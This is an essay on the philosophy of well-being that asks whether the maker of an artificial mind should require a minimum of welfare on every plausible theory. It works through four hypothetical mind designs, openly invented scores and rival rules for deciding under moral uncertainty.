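# Requiring a minimum of welfare on every plausible theory of well-being

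## Welfare floors and the three theories of well-being

A welfare floor is a minimum level of well-being that anyone who creates a mind must give it. The idea is of little use to parents, who do not choose what their children will enjoy or want. It matters more for the maker of an artificial mind, who might be able to choose both. Such a maker works from a mind design, a specification of what the new mind feels, wants, knows and does, and can compare many designs before building one.

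A maker's promise to give each new mind a decent minimum of welfare is incomplete until the maker says what welfare is. Some philosophers say it is pleasant experience, others getting what one wants, and others a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. They have not settled the dispute, and a mind that does well on one theory may do badly on another. One cautious response is a conjunctive floor, a rule that a mind design is acceptable only if it reaches the minimum on every plausible theory of well-being. Few writers defend this rule by name, so most of the case for and against it has to come from work on related questions.

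### What well-being is

In philosophy, well-being is what is good in itself for a subject. Money and medicine do not count, because they are good for people only through what they lead to. Not every kind of goodness counts either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. A donation to charity can also be morally good without necessarily making the donor's own life better. A welfare floor therefore concerns how things go for the created mind itself, which can be admirable or very useful to its maker and still fall below the floor.

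The most common view among philosophers is that a single theory of well-being fits every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. Some would instead accept one theory for humans and another for non-humans. If they are right, a theory could be true of humans and false of a created mind, so the mind's maker would have more to be uncertain about than which theory is true of humans.

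The division of the theories into three comes from Parfit's (1984) *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons*. Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the appendix, though only about ten pages long, has become influential in its own right. Philosophers now treat the division as standard, but it is partly an accident of history. Before desire accounts emerged as a rival, particularly in the later nineteenth century, many saw the debate as one between hedonists and everyone else.

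### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse for whoever lives it. It is attractive because agony is bad primarily for how it feels, and because it seems strange that something could make a difference to a person who never feels its impact. Both points appear in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a short guide from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches effective ways to raise well-being.

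Hedonists disagree about what makes an experience pleasant. Parfit denies that quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving an intellectual problem share any one felt quality. He thinks the common feature of pleasures is that the person having them wants them. He calls this view preference-hedonism and illustrates it with Freud, who refused pain-killing drugs near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On preference-hedonism, Freud chose the better state of mind, although the other was more pleasant. So a maker who is sure of hedonism and promises good experience still has to say whether that means experience that feels pleasant or experience that the one having it wants.

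The standard objection to hedonism comes from Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), which imagines a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience its user desires. The user would float in a tank, believing that they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because people want to do certain things and not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he argues that there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. Many also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In 1989 he added a case that doesn't involve a machine. Few parents would wish on their child a life of great satisfactions that all depended on deceptions, with friends who snicker in private and a mate who is secretly unfaithful. If only experience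 mattered, the deceptions would not make that life any worse.

Hedonists can accept that most people recoil from Nozick's experience machine and offer an explanation. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people absorbed in reading or games, so the habit of valuing such activities for their own sake would be worth having even if hedonism were true. Philosophers still dispute whether this explanation undermines the intuition or only shows where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism after a brief discussion of Nozick's case.

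### Preference theory and the grass-counter

Preference theory, also called desire theory, is the view that a life goes well to the extent that its subject gets what it wants. It avoids the experience machine objection, since a person who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating one. Economists also liked it because pleasure is private and hard to measure, whereas people's choices can be observed and reveal their preferences.

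Desire theories of well-being must specify which desires count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. It is not plausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so he turns to a version that counts only desires about one's own life. A harder case is a drug that, once someone injects you with it, makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Doses are always at hand and bring neither pleasure nor pain. If well-being were the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, the injection would benefit you. Parfit rejects that conclusion and prefers a theory that counts only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. Most people would globally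 prefer not to be addicts.

Parfit was writing about people who already exist. The maker of a created mind is in the position of the person who injects the drug, but the mind has no earlier self who would have preferred to stay free of it. The global version has a related weakness, which the Happier Lives Institute credits to the philosopher Michael Plant. If only the desires that individuals choose for themselves matter, they can make their lives go as well as possible by choosing desires that are trivially easy to fulfil, such as the desire to have hair.

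The best-known counterexample to preference theory is the grass-counter. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes an intelligent man with unusual mathematical skills whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls holds that a person's good is determined by the plan of life that is rational for them, and he accepts that counting grass is therefore good for this man. He assumes that the man's nature is to enjoy this activity and no other, and that there is no feasible way to alter his condition. Parfit's grass-counter knows that he could achieve great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. Parfit also describes a man who would most prefer a life of causing other people as much pain as he can without detection. He suggests that preference theory is in doubt if it implies that such lives could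 be the best ones for the people who lead them. Others accept that counting grass is the best life for a fully informed person who is not neurotic and still wants to do it.

Rawls's grass-counter enjoys his counting, so a hedonist has no complaint about his life either. Only someone who believes in goods beyond pleasure and preference satisfaction will think he is missing something. Rawls assumes that the man's condition cannot be changed, but the maker of a mind cannot assume this, because the maker can choose a different nature for the mind before it exists.

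### Objective-list theory and goods that leave their owner cold

According to objective-list theory, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a subject whether or not it wants or enjoys them. Parfit's examples of goods include rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. A list theorist can say directly what the person in the tank and the grass-counter lack. The theory also fits many people's view of the order of explanation. On the list theory, people do not want to be deceived because deception is bad for them, whereas a preference theorist holds that deception is bad for them because they do not want it.

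A life can score well on an objective list even if the person living it neither enjoys nor wants what it contains, which is a problem for list theories. Parfit describes how some hedonists reach their view by considering such a case. They ask whether knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who got no enjoyment from them and had no desire for them to continue. They answer no, and conclude that all the value lay in the enjoyment. Parfit objects that this conclusion assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge and enjoyment together might be worth a great deal to someone, even if knowledge without enjoyment is worth nothing and enjoyment without knowledge is worth little.

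But the hedonists' question remains a problem for the plain list theory. Many philosophers accept a resonance constraint, on which something can make a person better off only if that person has a favourable attitude toward it, or would have one if rational or informed. Some list theorists reject the constraint and accept the charge of élitism, arguing that an élitist theory can be true. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which well-being requires several of these elements together. Parfit tentatively suggests one at the end of his appendix.

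### The neutral level and the decent minimum

After choosing a theory, the maker still has to decide how high the floor should be. Well-being can be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony, which is worse for its subject than no life at all. The neutral level is the point on a theory's scale at which a life is neither good nor bad for its subject. On hedonism, a life is neutral when its pleasure and pain balance. For the summing version of preference theory, Parfit assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and a life is neutral when the numbers cancel. The neutral level is harder to find on an objective list theory, because someone would have to decide how much friendship or knowledge makes up for a given amount of deception.

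A floor at neutral guarantees much less than a floor at a decent minimum. If *w(d)* is the well-being that a mind design *d* gives its subject on some theory, with zero as the neutral level, then a floor at neutral requires *w(d)* ≥ 0, and a floor at a decent minimum requires *w(d)* ≥ *m* for some *m* > 0. Parfit describes a life that could easily fall between the two. It is always barely worth living, with nothing bad in it and a few small pleasures each day. He compares an indefinite number of such years with fifty years of great happiness, achievement and mutual love, and he does not believe that the long life would be better for him. A maker who promised only *w(d)* ≥ 0 could create any number of minds with lives like the long one and keep the promise.

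One reason to set the minimum above neutral has a parallel in population ethics, the study of how to evaluate populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) defines critical-level views as those that count only the well-being above some positive level and subtract any shortfall below it. If the critical level is 10, a thousand lives at level 4 are worth 4,000 on the total view and −6,000 on the critical-level view. These theories evaluate populations, not what a maker owes to each individual, so they support a raised floor only by analogy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a critical-level view a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value, and they mention digital beings that somebody runs for a single task and then shuts down. Such a being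 might be well off at every moment but have very little well-being over its whole life, so a maker who promises a decent minimum has to specify whether it applies to each moment or to the life as a whole.

Nobody has a reliable way to locate the neutral level of welfare, even for human beings. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, lists this among the unsolved problems of welfare measurement. Social scientists sometimes use the Cantril ladder, a scale on which people rate their own lives, and treat its midpoint as neutral. Most people place themselves below the midpoint, but there is reason to think they would draw the line between lives worth living and lives not worth living a good deal lower. The neutral level is also hard to describe without presupposing a theory of well-being. This matters for any rule that refers to several theories, because "neutral"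 may mean a different condition on each.

### Why the theories agree about people and may not agree about designed minds

Most people who make decisions for other human beings can ignore the differences between the three theories. A government that improves health, schooling or incomes helps its citizens on all three, because healthier, better-educated and richer people tend to suffer less, get more of what they want, and learn and achieve more. The Happier Lives Institute makes the same point about whole lives: a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on any plausible theory. The theories do not match perfectly, however. A high income raises life satisfaction, people's overall judgement of how their lives are going, more than it raises their momentary happiness, and life satisfaction is the measure that corresponds to global preference theory. The Institute says such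 differences are far from fully understood, but the known ones look small compared with the difference between a happy life and a wretched one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call this agreement a "contingent fact about our world" and trace it to two regularities. People can usually help one another by providing things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, education or health. The objective goods that people claim to want also usually seem to improve the quality of their experiences.

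Rawls's Aristotelian Principle may explain the second regularity, though he was writing about something else. According to the principle, other things equal, people prefer and get more enjoyment from activities that are more complex and draw on more of their developed abilities. If that is true, pleasure, desire and achievement will tend to go together in human lives. Rawls thinks natural selection must have favoured creatures of whom the principle holds, and he treats it as a tendency that other inclinations can override. He introduces the grass-counter to show what his definition of a person's good would imply for somebody who lacked this tendency. Even if evolution gave it to human beings, a designer need not copy it.

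Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the theories to disagree about lives in a civilisation advanced enough to design very different kinds of beings. Future beings might exist in bliss without knowledge, friendship or beauty, or have all their preferences satisfied but little positive experience. The Global Priorities Institute treats the matter as open. It notes in its agenda that one may think the leading theories rate many actual lives very similarly and diverge sharply only over imaginary cases such as the grass-counter. It then asks whether they also diverge over outcomes that could really come about, and by enough to change what people ought to prioritise. Neither text includes a measurement of the gap. The argument for divergence rests on what a designer could build. That is enough for someone drawing up a floor to proceed on for now, because the designer could then choose to create the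 kinds of lives that philosophers imagined to test theories of human well-being.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are mainly worried that the future will achieve only a small part of what it could have. A welfare floor raises the more modest question of whether a mind reaches a decent minimum. On an objective list theory that includes pleasure, a blissful but ignorant mind might miss almost everything worth having and still be above neutral, but it is much less clear that it would reach that minimum.

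A maker who has promised such a minimum, and who cannot tell which theory is true, could specify the promise in any of five ways:

- Every theory. The maker adopts the conjunctive floor and rejects any design that falls short on even one plausible theory.
- One theory. The maker picks the theory that seems most likely to be true, sets the minimum on that, and disregards the others.
- A weighted average. The maker assigns each theory a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, multiplies a design's well-being on each theory by the credence in it, and requires the sum to reach the minimum.
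- A bargain. The maker imagines a delegate for each theory, with more influence for the likelier theories, and builds what the delegates would agree on.
- A shared proxy. The maker looks for something that holders of all the theories accept as a sign, cause or part of well-being, and guarantees a minimum of that.

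## Asking for a minimum on every plausible theory

The conjunctive floor fits into one line of notation. Number the theories of well-being 1, 2, 3 and so on. For theory *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the maker's credence in it, *w*ᵢ(*x*) the well-being that mind design *x* gives its subject on that theory, and *f*ᵢ the minimum that the maker sets. Let *b* be a plausibility bar, the lowest credence at which a theory counts. Then:

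A design *x* is acceptable if and only if *w*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *f*ᵢ for every theory *i* with *p*ᵢ ≥ *b*.

This formulation is a reconstruction. Searches of the literature on digital minds, moral uncertainty and the ethics of having children found no published defence of the whole rule, though writers in all three fields defend parts of it or come close to defending all of it.

### Four designs

Suppose a maker takes hedonism, preference theory and objective-list theory seriously and has four designs to choose from. Bliss feels intense pleasure but knows and does almost nothing. Easy Wants has only preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy. Scholar pursues difficult intellectual projects and gets little enjoyment from them. All-rounder has moderate amounts of pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods.

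The first three are extreme, but each has some basis in Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They point out that boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure, and that a designer could loosen those limits. They also describe a mind that prefers that at least fourteen stars exist, and digital achievers who never lose motivation.

The scores below are invented. On each theory, 0 is the neutral level and 1 is the best that any design could achieve with the given resources.

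| Design | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective-list theory | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Easy Wants | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scholar | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| All-rounder | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the maker sets every minimum at 0.3, only All-rounder passes. Bliss falls short on preference theory and objective-list theory, Easy Wants on hedonism and objective-list theory, and Scholar on hedonism alone. But All-rounder isn't the best design on any theory. Someone certain of hedonism would build Bliss, someone certain of preference theory would build Easy Wants, and someone certain of objective-list theory would build Scholar.

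### What the rule needs and what it ignores

The maker needs a threshold on each theory to apply the rule, but no intertheoretic comparison, which is a statement of how much a unit of value on one theory is worth on another. Each inequality contains numbers from a single theory. If the maker switches to scoring objective-list theory out of 100, Scholar gets 100, All-rounder gets 35, the minimum becomes 30, and every verdict stays the same. Not needing intertheoretic comparisons is an advantage because there is no agreed way to make them. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an online essay, quotes the philosopher Tarsney, who illustrates the difficulty with two moral theories that agree about everything except whether pleasure or preference satisfaction matters.

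The maker still has to place very different minds on one scale for each theory, which is hard for preference theory. Shulman and Bostrom explain that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive constant leaves its choices unchanged, so the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Some methods avoid this problem by giving every agent's preferences equal say, but then a digital thermostat may get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. The maker can therefore give both Scholar and All-rounder 0.4 on preference theory only after solving a problem on which philosophers disagree.

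The maker's credence in a theory matters only in whether it meets the plausibility bar. Suppose the bar is 0.1. If credence in hedonism falls from 0.8 to 0.2, no verdict changes, but if it falls from 0.11 to 0.09, hedonism stops counting and Scholar, which passes on both remaining theories, becomes acceptable. Any rule with a cut-off is sensitive to small changes near it, but this is more troubling here because people's credences in philosophical theories are seldom precise to two decimal places.

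A surplus on one theory cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Scholar would still fail if its objective-list score were a thousand times higher, but it would pass if its hedonism score rose from 0.1 to 0.3. A design that passes will still pass if it gets better on some theories and worse on none. Suppose that *y* passes and *x* is at least as good as *y* on every theory. Then *w*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *f*ᵢ for each theory that counts, so *x* passes too.

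The rule does not rank the designs that pass. If the maker invents a fifth design that scores 0.35, 0.4 and 0.9, it passes alongside All-rounder, and the rule does not favor either. The choice is still easy, because the new design is at least as good on every theory and much better on one. But if two passing designs each win on a different theory, the maker needs a second rule, such as choosing the one with the highest average weighted by credence. Credences would then matter again, but only for choosing among designs that meet the minimum on every theory. If All-rounder were not available, all the original designs would fail, and the maker could not create any mind under the rule.

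### Maximin over theories

Maximin over theories is closely related to the conjunctive floor. Under this rule, the maker finds each design's lowest score on any theory and chooses the design whose lowest score is highest. This rule also selects All-rounder, whose lowest score is 0.35, compared with 0.1 for both Scholar and Easy Wants and 0.0 for Bliss.

The agreement depends on the example's common scale. Suppose the maker decides that the best life according to objective-list theory is worth only a fifth as much as the best life according to hedonism. Every objective-list score is then divided by five. All-rounder's lowest score drops to 0.07, while Scholar's stays at 0.1, its score on hedonism, so maximin now picks Scholar. Under the conjunctive floor, the objective-list minimum is also divided by five, from 0.3 to 0.06, and All-rounder still passes while Scholar still fails.

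Maximin also sets no level that counts as enough. It ranks a design that scores 0.36 on every theory above one that scores 0.35 on hedonism and 1.0 on the other two, though both clear a floor of 0.3. It also always selects something. Without All-rounder, it selects either Scholar or Easy Wants, even if the maker adds the option of creating nothing and scores that at 0 on every theory, because 0.1 is still higher. Maximin is therefore a good way to choose among designs that have already met a minimum, but a poor substitute for the minimum itself.

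Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, defends maximin for a related kind of choice, in which one option is better than the other or the two are equally good, but the agent cannot find out which. His example is a judge choosing between a ruling that fits the text of a constitution and one that fits the precedents. Moon treats such choices as decisions under ignorance rather than risk, and argues that the norm of maximising expected value does not apply to them. He does not discuss theories of well-being, but his argument would carry over to a maker who could not assign them any probabilities. A maker who thinks hedonism twice as likely as its rivals, however, is deciding under risk. The conjunctive floor suits someone in between, who can tell which theories are serious contenders but would not trust a more exact estimate.

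### The created mind's own claim

A reason to prefer the conjunctive floor to its rivals has to come from what the maker owes the mind. The most developed discussion of a similar obligation is about parents. Archard (2004), in *Wrongful Life*, asks whether it is wrong to conceive a child whose life will be barely worth living, when the parents could not have a child with better prospects. The bioethicists John Harris and John Robertson think it is not, because the child is no worse off than if the parents had never conceived it.

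Archard replies that parents can wrong a child without harming it. Anyone who knowingly and avoidably puts a child in a situation where it cannot enjoy a right violates that right, and conceiving a child while knowing that it will be unable to enjoy the right does this. Archard concludes that every child has a birthright to a reasonable prospect of a minimally decent life. Parents can violate this right even if the child benefits from existing, just as someone who steals an airline ticket wrongs its owner even if the plane crashes and the theft saves the owner's life. Archard also uses a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple conceive a child only because a slave owner has offered to buy it. Life as a slave may be better than no life, and the child would not have existed without the offer, but Archard and Kavka both find the couple's conduct outrageous.

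The maker of artificial minds is in this position much more often than a parent. A mind built to the Scholar design would arguably be a different individual from one built to the Bliss design, so a Bliss mind could not complain that it would have been better off as a Scholar. On Archard's view, it could still complain that it never got the decent minimum it had a right to. The maker also could not blame nature for the shortfall. Shulman and Bostrom note that the creator of a digital mind may have no obvious default to defer to, since programmers have to give it some set of preferences.

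Archard does not extend his argument to disagreement about well-being, but doing so takes only a few steps. If objective-list theory is true and the maker has built a Bliss mind, the maker has failed to provide the decent minimum it owed that mind. A score of 1.0 on hedonism does not satisfy the mind's claim to that minimum, because hedonism is then false and a high score on a false theory is worth nothing to the mind. The welfare of other minds does not satisfy it either, since the claim belonged to this one. A maker who does not know which theory is true can be sure of having met the claim only if the mind reaches the minimum on every theory that might be true.

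The weak point in this argument is the word "sure". A maker who builds Scholar is taking a risk with a single mind's own prospects, not sacrificing that mind for the benefit of others, and if all three theories are equally likely, Scholar's expected well-being is higher than All-rounder's. Archard's birthright is only to a *reasonable prospect* of a decent life, so it allows some risk. The literature on acceptable risk gives little guidance here because it has neglected uncertainty about which moral theory is right, as van de Poel (2025) observes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*.

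Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, use two diseases to discuss how much risk parents may take. Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease may face a 50 per cent chance of having inherited it. Steinbock and McClamrock think there may be a good argument that such a person can have children, because even those who develop the disease usually have about thirty healthy years first. They judge it wrong for a woman who knows she has HIV to conceive a child, although the risk of transmission at the time was lower, between 20 and 30 per cent. Infected children had short lives with considerable suffering, and their mothers were often too ill to care for them. Steinbock and McClamrock thus consider how bad a life might be and the family's circumstances, as well as the probability of a bad life.

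A maker who reasoned the same way might adopt a looser rule than the conjunctive floor and limit the total credence in theories on which a design falls short. With equal credences in the three theories, that total is two thirds for Bliss and for Easy Wants, one third for Scholar and zero for All-rounder. A limit of one quarter would rule out Scholar, but Scholar would become acceptable if the maker's credence in hedonism fell to 0.2. The looser rule gives the same verdicts as the conjunctive floor only if the limit is lower than the credence in every theory that counts. So the birthright argument supports requiring a minimum on theories that together have most of the maker's credence. It supports the full conjunctive floor only if a created mind's claim allows very little risk of falling below the minimum.

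### Consent, copies and permanent mistakes

There are reasons to think the tolerable risk is low for created minds. An adult can consent to risking their own basic interests, as in a dangerous operation, but a mind that does not exist yet cannot, and its later approval is a poor substitute. Steinbock and McClamrock imagine a district attorney who frames an innocent person to advance their own career. The victim gets the conviction overturned and becomes rich and famous by writing a book about it. Even if the victim is glad it all happened, the attorney still treated them unfairly.

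Approval is weaker still when the maker designed the mind to give it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that creators make AIs that are likely to approve of having been created, if the AIs can judge this. They add that creators should try to avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable even if it would approve, particularly to guard against "engineered consent to misery".

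Together, these two tests come closer than anything else in the literature on digital minds to requiring a minimum on every plausible theory of well-being. The approval test resembles one a preference theorist would set, and the test for absence of misery resembles one a hedonist would set, though Bostrom and Shulman do not present them as a hedge between theories. Neither test requires knowledge, friendship or achievement, so a Bliss mind that approved of its existence would pass both. Bostrom and Shulman also say that society must regulate AI reproduction to prevent the creation of minds without "adequately good lives", whether because of bad treatment or the mind's own constitution. They do not say what makes a life adequately good, and they offer all their propositions tentatively.

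Software is also easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could outnumber humans in a relatively short time, and that owners might often erase obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. Numbers alone do not favour the conjunctive floor, though a design that will have a million copies may seem to call for more caution. A disease that strikes a quarter of children will affect about 250,000 in a million. If the maker has a credence of 0.25 in a theory on which a design falls short, there is one chance in four that all million copies fall short and three in four that none do. The expected number is 250,000 in both cases. Multiplying every score by a million also does not change which design has the highest average.

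The number of copies matters if the maker has a special reason to avoid the outcome in which every mind falls short. It also matters if each mind has a separate claim, since one mistaken choice of theory would then wrong a million individuals. Bostrom and Shulman place the duty to consider an AI's welfare both on the original developer and on whoever causes a particular instance to exist, so someone who copies an existing design would have that duty to the new mind too.

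Permanence also makes a mistake about well-being more serious. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the first settlers beyond the solar system would control essentially all the resources that will ever be available, so moral errors made then could last. If makers could correct their mistakes, they might try Bliss and redesign it after learning more. But permanence is as much a reason to delay creating minds in large numbers as it is to adopt a conjunctive floor. The concern applies most directly to minds that are deleted after running briefly, because nobody can make up for a mistake to a mind that no longer exists.

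### Falling short on one count, on most, or on all

Writers who agree that parents owe a child a decent minimum disagree about how many kinds of deficiency violate it. Kavka, as Archard quotes him, calls a life restricted if it is seriously lacking in "one or more" of the main things that make human lives worth living. Archard requires only that the child can expect to enjoy "a good number" of the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, and says that parents do no wrong if the child is likely to miss out on one of them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that a child would have been better off unborn only if all its interests, whatever they might be, are doomed to defeat. Steinbock and McClamrock object that this covers only the rarest and most dismal cases and would exclude nearly all lives of slavery or early starvation.

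Kavka, Archard and Feinberg are discussing kinds of good, rights and interests within one life, not theories of well-being. If their standards were applied to theories, the four designs would fare differently under each. On a rule like Feinberg's, a design is unacceptable only if it falls short on every theory, so all four would pass. On a rule like Archard's, a design has to pass on most theories, which would allow Scholar as well as All-rounder. Only Kavka's "one or more" corresponds to the conjunctive floor.

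The analogy supports Archard's version in one respect. Kavka's definition is plausible for goods because a severe lack of any one of them may spoil an otherwise good life, but falling short on a false theory does not spoil a life. However, at most one of the rival theories is the whole truth, so meeting the minimum on most of them does not help if a design falls short on the correct one. A right is still worth having if a child enjoys only some of the others, whereas a score on a false theory has no value by itself. This is a reason to require a minimum on every plausible theory even if one accepts Archard's view about rights.

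Archard does not think the birthright is absolute. He imagines a catastrophe that leaves only two couples alive, whose children would have barely acceptable lives, and thinks the couples may have children to save the species and are perhaps obliged to. A maker who based the conjunctive floor on Archard's argument would have to allow a similar exception.

A minimum is a less ambitious goal than the one the philosophers Savulescu and Kahane recommend to parents. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life* (2009), they argue that couples have a significant moral reason to select the child who can be expected to enjoy the most well-being. In *Understanding procreative beneficence*, they say that one of the two best objections to their principle is that it requires a conception of human well-being. Robert Sparrow considers the difficulty of describing the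 best human life an independent reason to reject the principle. According to *First, Do No Harm*, other critics think parents need only choose children who are "good enough".

Requiring a minimum on every plausible theory is less vulnerable to this objection, but not immune. A maker who follows this rule doesn't have to say which theory is correct or what the best possible life would be, but does have to say what counts as a decent minimum on each theory.

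### Whether the rule is only indecision

A critic might say that requiring a minimum on every theory is only a way to avoid choosing between them, and that the maker will satisfy all three badly and create a mind that no theorist would have designed.

A cook making a meal for a stranger knows only that the stranger is allergic to nuts, milk or eggs, so the cook leaves out all three. The meal may be worse than any made by a cook who knew about the allergy, but this cook has decided not to risk the stranger's health on a guess. The conjunctive floor is just as definite. It rules out three of the four designs, including every design that a maker relying on a single theory would choose. The rule can conflict with maximising expected value, but that does not make it confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the standard principle may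 struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints, and a maker who owes each mind a minimum is treating that minimum as something like a constraint.

The critic has a better point about evidence. Suppose the bar is 0.05 and the maker has a credence of 0.9 in hedonism, 0.05 in preference theory and 0.05 in objective-list theory. The rule still requires the maker to reject Bliss, which is excellent on the theory that is very likely true, and build All-rounder, which is about a third as good on that theory. The cook would not leave out an ingredient that made the meal much better just to avoid a very small chance of a mild allergy. A maker who sees the minimum as one benefit among others should agree with the critic and weight each theory by its credence. The rule makes sense only for a maker who thinks that a one-in-ten chance of denying a mind what it is owed is too high, however good the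 mind's life would be otherwise.

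## Trusting one theory, or averaging over all of them

A maker who finds the conjunctive floor too cautious still has to choose a design without knowing which theory of well-being is true. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty, or how to act without knowing which moral theory is right, have developed two positions the maker could borrow. The maker could act on the theory that seems most credible, or weigh every theory by credence. Suppose the maker's credences are 0.40 in hedonism, 0.25 in preference theory and 0.35 in objective-list theory, and that Bliss, Easy Wants, Scholar and All-rounder keep their earlier scores.

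### Acting on the most credible theory

Philosophers call the first position My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, state roughly that a morally conscientious agent chooses an option that the most credible moral theory permits. The maker finds hedonism the most credible theory and so builds Bliss. By the maker's own credences, the mind then has a 60 per cent chance of getting less than the minimum of 0.3.

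Gustafsson and Torpman defend My Favourite Theory partly by arguing that it prescribes consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump or need a non-arbitrary way to compare value across theories. In a money pump, someone whose preferences run in a circle pays a little for each of several swaps and ends up with what they started with, minus the money. A maker who follows hedonism alone never has to compare a unit of well-being on hedonism with a unit on objective-list theory.

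MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object in *Moral Uncertainty* that the verdict depends on how one counts theories. Hedonism, for example, covers both preference-hedonism and the view that pleasures share a felt quality. If the maker splits the 0.40 evenly between these two views, each gets 0.20, objective-list theory becomes the favourite with 0.35, and the maker builds Scholar, despite having learned nothing new about what is good for a mind.

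Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. A maker of minds can hardly be certain of that, since they could design a mind that, like Freud, would rather think in torment. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that, on this test, any real person has only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. In their example, someone has a credence of 2 per cent in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Under My Favourite Theory, she should act as a utilitarian, although she is 98 per cent sure that utilitarianism is false. Objective lists differ in what they include and how much each item counts, so a maker's credence in them could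 be divided in the same way.

We could avoid this by counting options instead of theories and choosing the option most likely to be right. That is still Bliss as long as both kinds of hedonist rank it first. But this rule, like My Favourite Theory, doesn't account for how much is at stake. In a review of *Moral Uncertainty*, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Rosenqvist (2024) describes neighbours who wanted some friendly rats killed and saw nothing morally wrong with it, because they were certain that rats had no moral standing. Even if they were 99.9 per cent certain, he argues, killing a rat would be comparable to leaving out bait with a 0.1 per cent risk of killing a child, which they would clearly judge wrong. The stakes are also large when someone creates new minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of blissful "happiness machines" without autonomy or growth,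 which might lose almost everything of value on an objective-list theory. If only experience matters, a future of striving and understanding could be a comparable loss.

Gustafsson, who has defended the rule, raises another problem for it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that it sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value, on every theory the agent has any credence in, than the opposite choices would have been. In an invented example, a maker's favourite theory changes each year, so that each of three theories has a credence of 0.4 for one year and 0.3 for the other two. Each year the maker changes the design to add 1 unit of well-being on the current favourite, which removes 0.8 on each of the others. After three years the design is 0.6 units worse on all three theories. Weighing the theories by credence would have ruled out every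 change, since 0.4 × 1 is less than 0.6 × 0.8. But other forms of weighing may still face the problem, which Gustafsson thinks extends to several approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparisons, including two described below.

### Weighing every theory

The second position is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. If the maker's only reasons come from the mind's own well-being, a design's expected choiceworthiness is the credence-weighted average of its scores:

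- Bliss: 0.40 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.0 = 0.45
- Easy Wants: 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.325
- Scholar: 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 0.49
- All-rounder: 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.3625

A maker who averages over the theories builds Scholar. Hedonism is more credible than objective-list theory, but Scholar's advantage over Bliss on preference theory is enough to put it ahead. So neither trusting one theory nor averaging leads to All-rounder, the only design that meets the minimum on every theory. Applying the minimum to the average would not help either, because all four designs average at least 0.3.

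MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, observe that philosophers often treated maximizing expected choice-worthiness as the default without giving much argument for it. The main argument is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. People use the same decision theory for uncertainty about the weather, elections and disease, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral claims. Moral claims can be assigned probabilities even if moral truths are necessary. The digits of π are necessary too, and someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is 7.

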